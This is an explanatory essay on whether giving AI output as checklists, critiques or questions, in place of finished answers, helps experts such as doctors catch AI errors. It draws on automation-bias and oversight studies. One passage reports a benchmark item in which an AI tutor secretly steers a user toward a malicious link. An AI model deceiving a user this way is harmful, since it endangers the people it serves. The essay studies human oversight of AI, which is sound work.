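# Does presenting AI output as a checklist instead of an answer help people catch its errors?

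## The forms of AI assistance and how error-catching is measured

In many fields, AI systems now draft work such as a diagnosis or a piece of code, and an expert decides whether to use it. The drafts are sometimes wrong, so it matters a good deal whether the expert notices. Psychologists have studied this problem since automation spread through aircraft cockpits, and medical researchers took it up when computers began to read heart traces and warn about prescriptions. In AI safety, it is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can judge the output of AI systems more capable than they are.

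Much of this work assumes that an AI system offers a conclusion and a person accepts or rejects it. The system can also comment on work an expert has already done, list things to check, or ask questions and leave the conclusion to the expert. Experiments are needed to show whether the form of assistance changes how many errors the expert catches.

### One case in four forms

Patients often write to their doctors through a hospital's website, and language models now draft many of the replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counts 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025; in live pilots, clinicians had to edit nearly all of the drafts before sending them. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reported that its doctors could have sent 58% of the replies drafted by GPT-4, a model long since surpassed, unedited, and that 7% of the drafts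 would have been unsafe if sent that way. Newer drafts still need checking. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* (July 2026) reports that Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 real messages and found that AI drafts skipped follow-up questions and contained inaccurate medical details. Medication dosages are among the details that clinicians frequently revise in AI-drafted consultation notes, according to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026).

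Take an invented case. A patient with diabetes stopped taking metformin, a common drug for the condition, and writes to ask what dose to restart. The old prescription was 1,000 mg twice a day. A blood test from last week, further down the record, shows that the patient's kidneys now work at about a third of normal capacity, and at that level common guidance allows roughly half the old dose. An AI system might help the doctor in any of these ways:

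| Form | What the doctor receives | What the doctor still has to do | How the AI can let the doctor down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished answer | A complete reply telling the patient to restart at 1,000 mg twice a day | Accept, edit or reject it | The dose is wrong |
| Critique | A comment on the doctor's own reply: this dose looks too high for last week's kidney result | Decide whether the comment is right | It overlooks a real fault or objects to a sound reply |
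| Checklist | Items to verify: dose against latest kidney test, other medicines, allergies | Carry out each check and settle the dose | The kidney item is missing |
| List of questions | What did the latest kidney test show? Why did the patient stop? | Find the answers and draw the conclusion | The questions lead away from the kidneys |

These forms overlap. "Is the dose right for these kidneys?" could be a checklist item or an open question, though the doctor ticks off a checklist item and has to supply an answer to an open question. A critique is closer to a finished answer than it may seem, because it states a conclusion about one part of the work. It can also address a draft by another AI. Goddard, who did doctoral research on computer advice in medicine at City University London, distinguishes advice that takes account of what the user already thinks, which is closer to critique, from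 a recommendation that stands on its own.

An AI can give a doctor a checklist *in place of* an answer, so that the doctor works out the dose with no figure on the screen, or *beside* an answer, so that the doctor reads "1,000 mg twice a day" and then a list of things to verify about it. Most experiments test the second arrangement, but whether checklists should replace answers is a question about the first. Results from one can't be assumed to apply to the other, because a doctor who has already seen a plausible dose may go through the list in a different frame of mind.

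The timing of AI assistance is a separate choice from its form. A hospital could have the doctor write down a dose before seeing the draft. This is a forcing step (called a "cognitive forcing function" in the literature), which is any step that makes the user think before going on. An AI system that the doctor consults only after recording a judgement is a second reader. Either arrangement can be combined with any row of the table.

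### Commission, omission and reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. The standard definition, which comes from Mosier and colleagues and is quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, includes two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when the doctor sends the draft and the patient takes twice the safe dose. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not point it out. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article on medication safety, gives the example of a user who does nothing about an excessive dose because the program failed to warn of it.

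*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) measured both omission and commission errors. In the experiment, 120 medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system, sometimes with correct warnings, sometimes with faulty ones and sometimes with none. Faulty software raised omission errors by 24.5% to 33.3% compared with no software, depending on the task. Commission errors, where students followed a false warning, occurred in 51.7% to 65.8% of cases. These warnings are closer to critiques than to finished answers, which suggests that automation bias may not be limited to one form of help.

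Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. Both terms describe behaviour. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that trust is a state of mind and only loosely linked to behaviour. A programmer, for example, may doubt a suggested piece of code and accept it anyway to save time. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" itself, at least for cases where a person misses something that an alerting system also missed. The word implies that the person trusted the machine too much, and therefore that training is the remedy, but several mechanisms can produce the same miss and training does not address all of them. The objection seems fair, because a doctor who overlooks an overdose when the software gives no alert may have relied on the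 software, or may have looked at the dose and not known the kidney threshold.

"Omission" causes more trouble than any other word in this literature, because writers use it for three different events:

- A person misses a problem because the aid was silent. This is the omission error of automation bias research.
- A person skips a step on a checklist. Studies of pilots and surgical teams often mean this.
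- Content is missing from the AI's own output. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, the plan for a study of AI-written discharge documents, lists missing warnings and missing follow-up appointments under "omissions" and files wrong dosages separately, as factual errors. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* describes a bad case: a doctor had recorded changes to half a dozen medicines, and the model's instructions for the patient mentioned no medication at all.

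In the metformin case, all of these could lead to the same overdose. If the AI's checklist lacks the kidney item, content is missing, and a doctor who therefore never opens the blood test commits an omission error. If the item is there and the doctor ticks it without looking at the test, the doctor has skipped a check. A better list would help only in the first case. The terms are clearest if "omission error" refers only to a problem missed because an aid did not flag it, with "skipped check" and "missing content" used for the other two.

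### What the reviews of automation bias counted

Two reviews supply most of the general figures on automation bias. Goddard's review, published in a journal with two co-authors in 2012, started from 13,821 papers and kept 74, with the largest groups from health care and aviation. Most of these studies found that people did better overall with an aid than without one. Goddard focused on the cases where the aid was wrong.

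Goddard pooled four health-care studies that were similar enough to combine. In three, clinicians read electrocardiograms with or without a computer's interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in drug orders that were either computer-generated or handwritten. Participants shown faulty computer output made the wrong decision 231 times out of 427 (54%), compared with 172 out of 407 (42%) in control groups without it. Faulty output therefore raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter (pooled risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

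The 42% error rate without the computer matters as much as the ratio. These were hard cases, and many participants would have got them wrong anyway. A study without a control group would have attributed the entire 54% error rate to the computer. The pooled results also combine somewhat different tasks, since the nurses were comparing two ways of writing an order and received no advice in the ordinary sense.

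A more direct measure is the "negative consultation", in which a person has the right answer, consults the aid and changes to a wrong one. Goddard found four studies that reported it, with rates from 6% to 11% of cases. In one of them, from 1999, people switched from a wrong diagnosis to a right one after consulting the aid in 12% of cases, and from right to wrong in 6%. In another, from 2005, correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, although 7% of answers went from right to wrong. None of the four had a control group for this measure, and people sometimes change a right answer without any prompting. Even so, the aids in the 1999 and 2005 studies did more good than harm, so counting only the harm would be misleading.

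For *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) screened 890 papers and kept 40, only six of them from health care. They found automation bias in single tasks, typically diagnosis, where the aid's output was hard to check, although the prevailing view among human-factors researchers was that it arises only when people do several tasks at once. The finding is suggestive at best, because few of the studies tested the bias statistically against a control condition. Lyell and Coiera call this difficulty high verification complexity and suggest that designers lower the mental load of checking. A checklist could do that for the metformin reply by sending the doctor straight to the kidney result, or it could add five more things to read.

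Both reviews are indirect evidence on which form of assistance to choose. They cover people who had an aid, often comparing them with people who had none, but they do not compare people given a checklist with people given an answer.

### Hits, false alarms and suspicion

A fair measure of error-catching has to include how reviewers handle correct AI output as well as incorrect output. If a study counted only responses to incorrect output, a doctor who rejected every draft would score perfectly, because they would never make a commission error (accepting output that is wrong).

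To measure error-catching, experimenters need to know which outputs are wrong, so they usually plant mistakes themselves, called seeded errors. A reviewer then flags whatever looks wrong. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs the reviewer flags.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1950s, combines the two rates. Imagine that each draft gives the reviewer a certain amount of unease. Wrong drafts give more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer flags any draft that exceeds some personal cut-off. Two things can then differ between reviewers: how far apart the groups lie, and where the cut-off is. The theory estimates them separately:

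d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z takes a share and gives the point on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has that share of the curve below it. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The sensitivity, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups of drafts in the reviewer's mind, and a d′ of zero means the reviewer is guessing. The criterion, c, is the cut-off, which is positive for a reviewer who is reluctant to flag and negative for one who flags readily.

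Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply this theory to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair AI output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that sensitivity comes from searching for cues that something is wrong, which overseers can miss if the interface is badly designed or they have too little time. If a checklist works as its supporters hope, it presumably raises d′ by helping people notice cues such as the blood test.

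A checklist could also work by making people nervous. In an invented example, a reviewer sees 100 AI drafts, 20 of them wrong, without a checklist. The reviewer then sees a new set of the same difficulty with a checklist beside each draft.

| | Draft alone | Draft with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged, of 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Correct outputs flagged, of 80 | 4 | 12 |
| Hit rate H | 0.40 | 0.60 |
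| False-alarm rate F | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| z(H) | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| z(F) | −1.64 | −1.04 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.39 | 1.29 |
| Criterion c | 0.95 | 0.39 |

With the checklist, the reviewer catches 12 errors instead of 8, but false alarms triple from 4 to 12. The reviewer's d′ falls slightly and c falls by more than half, so the checklist has made the reviewer more suspicious but no better at telling right from wrong. If the reviewer had caught the same 12 errors with only 4 false alarms, d′ would have risen to 1.90, meaning the reviewer had become better at telling them apart. Researchers could not distinguish these two outcomes in an experiment that showed people only wrong outputs.

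The small fall in d′ could easily be due to chance. With only 20 wrong outputs, each estimate of d′ has a standard error above 0.3, much larger than the gap of 0.1, and many experiments have fewer wrong outputs. Greater suspicion can still be useful. If a missed overdose does far more harm than an unnecessary second look, a hospital may want doctors to have a lower cut-off. It could perhaps achieve this more easily by telling them that the drafts are often wrong.

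The error rate in the example, one in five, is high for real use but ordinary for an experiment. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study in African primary care, found fabricated or clinically inaccurate content in 50 of 1,469 AI responses, or 3.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, describes a mammogram experiment in which the suggestion was wrong in 12 of the 40 cases in the main test. Experimenters use high error rates because they need enough errors to count, but people who see a mistake in about one case in three may well become warier than people who see one in thirty.

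The method also works only if each output is clearly right or wrong and the reviewer clearly accepts or rejects it. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's answer can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, and a reviewer who rewrites one sentence of a reply has neither accepted nor rejected it. When the AI gives a checklist instead of an answer, there is no draft to flag. In that case, the fair comparison is between the errors in the final replies sent to patients, whether the AI or the person introduced them.

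### Two baselines

Final results, unlike hit rates, also let us compare AI-assisted experts with both experts working alone and a policy of accepting whatever the AI says. There is no reason to use the assistance if experts do as well without it, and no reason to employ a reviewer to catch errors if accepting every AI output gives equally good results.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI tools sometimes improve clinicians' decisions compared with working unaided and sometimes do not, often for unclear reasons. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a June 2026 review of 57 studies, found over-reliance and related biases in ten studies and under-reliance in others, where clinicians dismissed alerts or distrusted the AI.

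The worked example can be carried one step further. Suppose the reviewer redoes every flagged case from scratch, and gets the same share of those right as of cases in general. Accepting everything yields 80 correct results in 100. With the draft alone, 76 correct outputs go through untouched and the reviewer redoes 12. With the checklist, 68 go through and the reviewer redoes 24. The totals then depend on how good the reviewer is:

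| Reviewer's accuracy without AI | No AI | Accept everything | Draft alone | Draft with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 80 | 83 | 82 |
| 75% | 75 | 80 | 85 | 86 |
| 95% | 95 | 80 | 87 | 91 |

When the reviewer is right 60% of the time, the checklist does slightly worse than the draft alone, because it sends more good answers back to be redone by someone less accurate. The two break even at a reviewer accuracy of two-thirds. When the reviewer is right 95% of the time, the checklist beats the draft by four cases, but both do worse than switching the AI off. The table's assumption is generous, since flagged cases are probably harder than average and the reviewer has already seen the AI's version. Still, the same checklist, with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, can help one expert and hinder another, and the score for accepting every AI answer rises as models improve.

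## The case for giving a finished answer, and the errors experts miss in one

The plainest argument for finished answers applies when accepting every AI answer gives better results than an expert working alone. A checklist that leaves the answer out will then lead to more errors, because the expert has to work the answer out again. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology study, notes that evaluations often find language models as accurate as doctors and sometimes more so. In one trial covered by *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors working through complex written cases with conventional resources had a median score of 74% for diagnostic reasoning. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, and today's models are far stronger.

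The same trial also provides evidence against the argument, because a second group of doctors, who could use GPT-4, scored 76% and so lost nearly all of the model's advantage. The trial did not establish why. The review suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, which leaves doctors unable to tell good advice from bad. In breast screening, by contrast, the AI marks a spot on the image and the radiologist looks at it. A Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, and AI support reduced the reading work by 44%.

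Experience may also matter. According to *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

### Answers that are cheap to verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) presents a general theory based on the effort of checking an AI's answer. In its main example, an AI reports that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Someone who sees only that answer has to trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can trace it in seconds, and needs to solve the maze only if the line runs through a wall. NP-complete problems have the same asymmetry, since a proposed solution is quick to check but finding one probably takes exponential time.

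Fok and Weld conclude that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Whether it faithfully describes how the AI reached that answer matters much less for a single decision. Their goal is "complementary performance", where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

In the ideal case the arithmetic is very favourable. Suppose the AI is right with probability a, the person working alone is right with probability h, and the person can always tell whether the AI's answer is right. The person accepts the right answers and works out the rest, so together they are right with probability

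a + (1 − a)h

This assumes that the cases the AI gets wrong are no harder for the person than the others. Fok and Weld apply it to an AI that sorts images correctly only 10% of the time. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82% with its help, and someone who is 50% accurate would reach 55%. In the earlier example, where 80 of the 100 drafts were right, perfect checking would raise the best reviewer's accuracy from 95% to 99%. If people could verify perfectly, withholding the answer would never make them more accurate.

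In 24 of the 29 experimental comparisons that Fok and Weld list, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer, usually because it showed which features had influenced the AI's decision. In 21 of those 24, the person and the AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. In the other three, people did just as well with only the AI's answer and confidence score. In the remaining five comparisons, the explanation did allow verification, and the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The split is suspiciously clean, since Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were published. The five successes also come from mazes, trivia and question-answering, not professional work.

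One of their examples shows how an explanation can reassure without verifying anything. An AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it, such as praise for the special effects. The highlights are accurate, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. A reader who looks only at the highlights will accept the wrong answer.

Even in the maze, a valid route proves that a solution exists, but a route that hits a wall does not prove that there is none. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where the person must decide which is nearest. They predict that drawing only the route to the AI's chosen exit would help little, because the person would still have to find the other two routes, but that drawing all three would help a great deal.

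The metformin reply has this second structure. A draft that recommends 1,000 mg and links to the old prescription lets the doctor confirm that the patient used to take that dose, which is irrelevant. The doctor could see the mistake at once if the draft showed last week's kidney result next to the dose, but an AI that had taken that result into account would probably have recommended a different dose. Attached evidence works well for catching information the AI misread, but much less well for catching information it overlooked.

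A check can be useful without being complete. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who ran the maze experiment on Fok and Weld's list, attribute over-reliance to people weighing the effort of checking against what they expect to gain, and accepting the answer when the effort looks too great. Suppose one draft in 30 is wrong and a doctor would give up an hour to avoid sending a wrong one. A reliable check is then worth two minutes of the doctor's time. The doctor will skip the check if finding the kidney result takes three minutes, but will look if the result is already on the screen. If only one draft in 300 is wrong, the check is worth just 12 seconds. So as models improve, their answers need to be quicker to check, or people will reasonably stop checking them.

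It is also unclear how often checking an answer takes less time than producing one. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would have spent writing the replies themselves.

Fok and Weld also object to judging reliance by how each case turns out. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, following the AI is sensible even in the rare case where it is wrong. They would call reliance appropriate whenever the AI is *expected* to do better than the person. By that standard, some of the commission errors that experimenters count result from appropriate reliance. The standard is harder to apply when a quick look would have revealed the mistake.

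### What people do with right and wrong answers

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than most studies to testing whether withholding answers reduces accuracy. Its 1,886 questions included graduate-level science, comprehension of long stories, factual look-ups and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The model was GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. The researchers recruited lay people online who had experience evaluating AI, and gave each question to several of them.

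The comparison of kinds of help used the questions where the model was least confident, 122 of them in the final test. One group worked without help from the study. A second saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For a third, the model split each question into subtasks, and people answered those on which its confidence was low. The table gives the share of correct answers.

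| | No help | Top two answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |
| All 122 questions | 28.4% | 38.3% | 26.3% |

Showing the top two answers raised accuracy by a statistically significant 17.4 points where the model was right (p = 0.006). Where the model was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could well be chance (95% confidence interval −2.2 to +12.7). Xu and colleagues interpret this difference as evidence of over-reliance. Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they did not distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones very well.

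The same table can fairly be read as support for finished answers. People who saw the model's answers did much better on one set of questions and not detectably worse on the other, which is a better result for this view than talk of over-reliance suggests. However, participants saw two candidate answers rather than one finished answer. The second can be right when the first is wrong, and seeing two may remind people that the question is open. In some of the science and reasoning questions, the right answer was listed second and participants seem to have settled on the first.

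The participants behind the subtask column saw the model's proposed answer to every subtask, along with its confidence. On average, fewer than two of the roughly nine subtasks per question required a person's input. GPT-5-mini then combined everything into the final answer, so a participant could get each subtask right and still be marked wrong. The column is therefore not a clean measure of what happens when people don't get the answer, though the paper's discussion treats it as one.

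The worst failures came from the model's choice of subtasks. In one transcript, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the transcript into ten subtasks about gardening, which the tutor was supposedly teaching, and none of them asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The subtask group scored zero on all 17 deception questions. The model had answered 14 of them correctly, and those 14 make up almost a third of the 46 questions in the table's first row. Without them, the subtask group's accuracy in that row works out to just over 50%, while the group with no help could have scored at most 45% on the same questions. The low figure of 35.8% is therefore due more to a bad way of dividing questions than to withholding answers.

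The group given no help could still search the web and use other AI tools, as long as its members did not rely on them exclusively. No group received a list of things to check in an answer.

Across the full set of questions, the model was wrong and the majority of unaided people were right on only 8.9%. Without assistance, human review could have corrected the model on roughly that share of questions at most, however well the review was organised. Domain experts could presumably have corrected more, though a stronger model would have left them fewer errors to correct.

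### Evidence beside the answer

Attaching evidence to an answer can help people catch errors only if they read the evidence, and they often don't. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier studies of AI answers with links to outside sources, between 10% and 28% of people clicked the links. The paper's own experiment put the evidence in the same window as the answer, behind a single click.

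In one study, 208 lay people judged an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The system was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a small open model that is now old, and its verdicts were right for half of the claims. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a percentage for certainty. Everyone could open two evidence documents per claim. They then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, with five minutes for each claim.

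Overall, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. That share was 83% in the group without a written explanation, and 55% and 57% in the other two groups. An explanation may have told people enough to decide, or only made them feel that they knew enough.

Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. Counting unused verdicts as flagged gives a d′ of about 1.0, where a higher d′ means people were better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The three groups hardly differed, ranging from 0.98 to 1.03, so the explanations didn't improve people's judgment when they had the evidence available. The explanations did no detectable harm either, although earlier fact-checking studies had found that fluent explanations mislead people.

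This supports placing evidence close to the answer, but it doesn't test whether evidence helps. Every group had the documents, so nobody knows how many wrong verdicts people would have accepted without them. The task also makes reviewers look better than they are, because half of the verdicts were wrong and the documents were short. Participants could also safely choose "do more research" without any penalty, which a doctor with 40 messages to answer can't do as freely.

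Professionals also keep looking at the original material when it is easy to inspect. Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, tracked the eye movements of 30 pharmacists who compared photographs of dispensed pills with reference images. When AI advice was on the screen, the pharmacists directed 19% to 26% of their glances to it, but they looked at the dispensed pills as often as before. They spent longer on the images when the advice was wrong. However, comparing two pictures is among the easiest kinds of verification, and these results don't show how many dispensing errors the pharmacists caught.

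### The errors that get through

The objection to finished answers is that experts miss serious mistakes in them, even ones they know enough to catch. Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area review 18 AI-drafted replies to patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and the average doctor missed two-thirds of the errors. One doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said the drafts were trustworthy.

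Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors, which doctors could have caught in different ways. One was a misspelt medicine name. Another was out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination, which a doctor could check only against current guidance. The other two were missed emergencies. One patient had signs of a possible blood clot. The other was a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, but the draft gave advice for a stomach bug. Only five doctors caught the ketoacidosis error. A link to sound advice about stomach bugs would not have helped, because the draft's advice was already right for a stomach bug and the error was in the diagnosis. To catch it, doctors had to assess the patient's message independently of the draft.

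Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each erroneous draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft without correcting the error. This is a concern for hospitals that count edits as a sign of careful review.

The experiment shows how often doctors pass on errors, but not how many of those errors the drafts caused, because no group wrote replies from scratch. Some doctors might have missed the ketoacidosis even without a draft. No group received a checklist either. The experiment was also a simulation with 20 volunteers, and in practice doctors discard most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of them. Discarding drafts reduces the number of patients at risk, but it doesn't make the review of any single draft more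 reliable.

The largest effect comes from Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, in which 12 of 40 cases had wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists rated each image on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. Ten cases with correct suggestions came first, to establish trust. Inexperienced readers chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

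These drops combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The radiologists did not rate the same images unaided, so it is unclear how many of the 12 they would have got wrong anyway. A BI-RADS category is also a poor example of the kind of answer Fok and Weld defend, since a reader can hardly verify it without judging the whole image again. The problem may not be specific to AI, since the same review cites an experiment in which wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

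Doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included this skill. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

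The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so this finding is more about the doctors than the model, and a newer model would not obviously change it. The trial compared good advice with bad. It had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better alone. It also had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped, only that 20 hours of it did not fully protect these doctors from bad advice. No group used a checklist.

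The influence of AI advice can be harder to detect in ordinary clinical work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared notes by doctors who had the chatbot's assessment with notes by doctors who did not. An automated classifier could barely tell them apart. The researchers read this as evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the AI's conclusions, but the notes would also have been similar if the AI had mostly agreed with what the doctors were going to write.

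The medical experiments on wrong advice lack a group of people doing the same work without AI, but *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) has one. The study randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published social science results and looked for mistakes in the original computer code. Teams without AI reproduced 94% of the results and teams using ChatGPT reproduced 91%, a negligible difference, but the teams without AI found significantly more major coding errors. In a third condition, ChatGPT did most of the work with little supervision, and those teams reproduced 37%. That last figure reflects the model's ability and is surely out of date.

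The result on coding errors is harder to dismiss because it suggests that access to an AI can make experts worse at finding serious errors. But it doesn't show that finished answers caused this. The teams used ChatGPT as a general assistant and could have asked it for code, criticism or a list of things to check. To separate the effects of these, the study would have had to control which kind of help each team got.

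Biro's experiment would be easy to extend in that way. One group of doctors would get the drafts, a second only the patients' messages, a third the messages and a checklist, and a fourth the drafts and the same checklist. The researchers would then count the errors in the final replies to all 18 messages. Without the second group, they couldn't tell how many of the errors came from the drafts. Without the third and fourth, the finding that doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts is a reason to look for something better than a finished answer, but it isn't evidence that a checklist would be better.

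## The case for asking questions instead of giving the answer

Nothing in the draft about a stomach bug prompted doctors to consider ketoacidosis. People who favour questions think the finished answer itself is the problem, because someone who already has a plausible conclusion tends to look for reasons to accept it, and the AI's explanation supplies them. If the AI gives only a question, or evidence on both sides, the person has to do the reasoning.

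Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, makes this argument by comparing two imaginary friends. Bluster always announces the best decision, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and offers evidence for and against it. When Miller polled the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. This preference is weak evidence that Prudence's approach works better, because Miller also cites an experiment in which people least liked the designs that best reduced over-reliance.

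Miller proposes "evaluative AI", software that behaves like Prudence. In one example, a doctor must assign a skin lesion to one of seven categories. The system highlights three plausible ones without ranking them, and the doctor picks one to examine. If the doctor picks basal cell carcinoma, the system shows the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the asymmetric shape and itchiness as evidence against it. The doctor can then examine the other candidates the same way. In the metformin case, if a doctor proposed 1,000 mg, the system would show the old prescription as evidence for that dose and the kidney result as evidence against it.

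The proposal draws on research showing that experts typically use intuition to narrow down the options and then look for evidence about each one left. Miller cites a 2003 study by Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This supports showing people contrary evidence more than it supports withholding answers, because the best trainees started from an answer, although it was their own.

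Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent, fairly high-stakes decisions where the person is accountable and has time to explore. AI recommendations may still be best for decisions made at scale, which could well include routine patient messages.

Valdemar Danry and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab developed a narrower technique called AI-framed questioning. The AI assesses an argument and turns the information behind its assessment into a question for the reader. Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, wants AI to act as a "provocateur" that criticises people's work and prompts them to think about it. In *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024), Sarkar describes the provocateur as mainly a tool of thought, not of work. *Questions* (2025) sets out a taxonomy, inspired by Socratic questioning, of the questions a "reflection machine" could ask decision-makers.

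### Danry's experiment

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. Some participants received no feedback from the AI, some received a causal explanation, which gives the reason for the AI's assessment, and the rest received the relevant information as a question.

Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design guidance, reproduces one of the items. It is a statement that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity, and the only support given is that a British equality bill from 2010 did not last. The AI asks whether the failure of one bill means that other government actions would fail too. A causal explanation might read: "This is invalid, because the failure of one bill doesn't show that other measures would fail."

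People who received questions were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than people who received causal explanations or no feedback. Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you!* gives rough figures for one item, which claimed that violent video games cause aggression because a player had stabbed an opponent after losing a game. About half of the participants who saw only the statement form accepted the reasoning. When the AI asked whether one aggressive player means that every player will be aggressive, 70% spotted the fault. This short summary does not separate the explanation group from the group without feedback, so its figures only loosely indicate the size of the effect.

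The finding concerns only flawed statements, and people could catch more of those just by becoming more suspicious, without getting better at telling flawed statements from valid ones (a higher d′). People often ask "Does it follow that…?" when they think the answer is no, so the question could also lead readers to reject more of the valid statements.

MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, a project page for the experiment that lists 210 participants, reports that questions also increased people's desire to verify information with other sources. For a doctor, that desire could matter more than the question itself if it led to the blood test. But people who want to check may not do so, as the low click rates on source links suggest.

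### From short arguments to expert drafts

Danry and colleagues describe the AI in their experiment as always correct, so participants were looking for errors in the statements, not in the AI's output. Anyone who followed the AI's causal explanations would have judged every statement correctly. If people given those explanations still missed flaws, they under-relied on the AI by failing to use correct advice. The experiment is good evidence that a question can get people to use correct AI feedback on an argument, but it did not test whether questions help people catch an AI's mistakes.

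The questions also gave away much of the answer. To ask whether one failed bill proves that all government action fails, the AI must already have found the weak step in the argument, so the reader only has to agree that it is weak. This makes the technique close to a critique phrased as a question, and how well it works depends on how well the AI diagnoses the fault.

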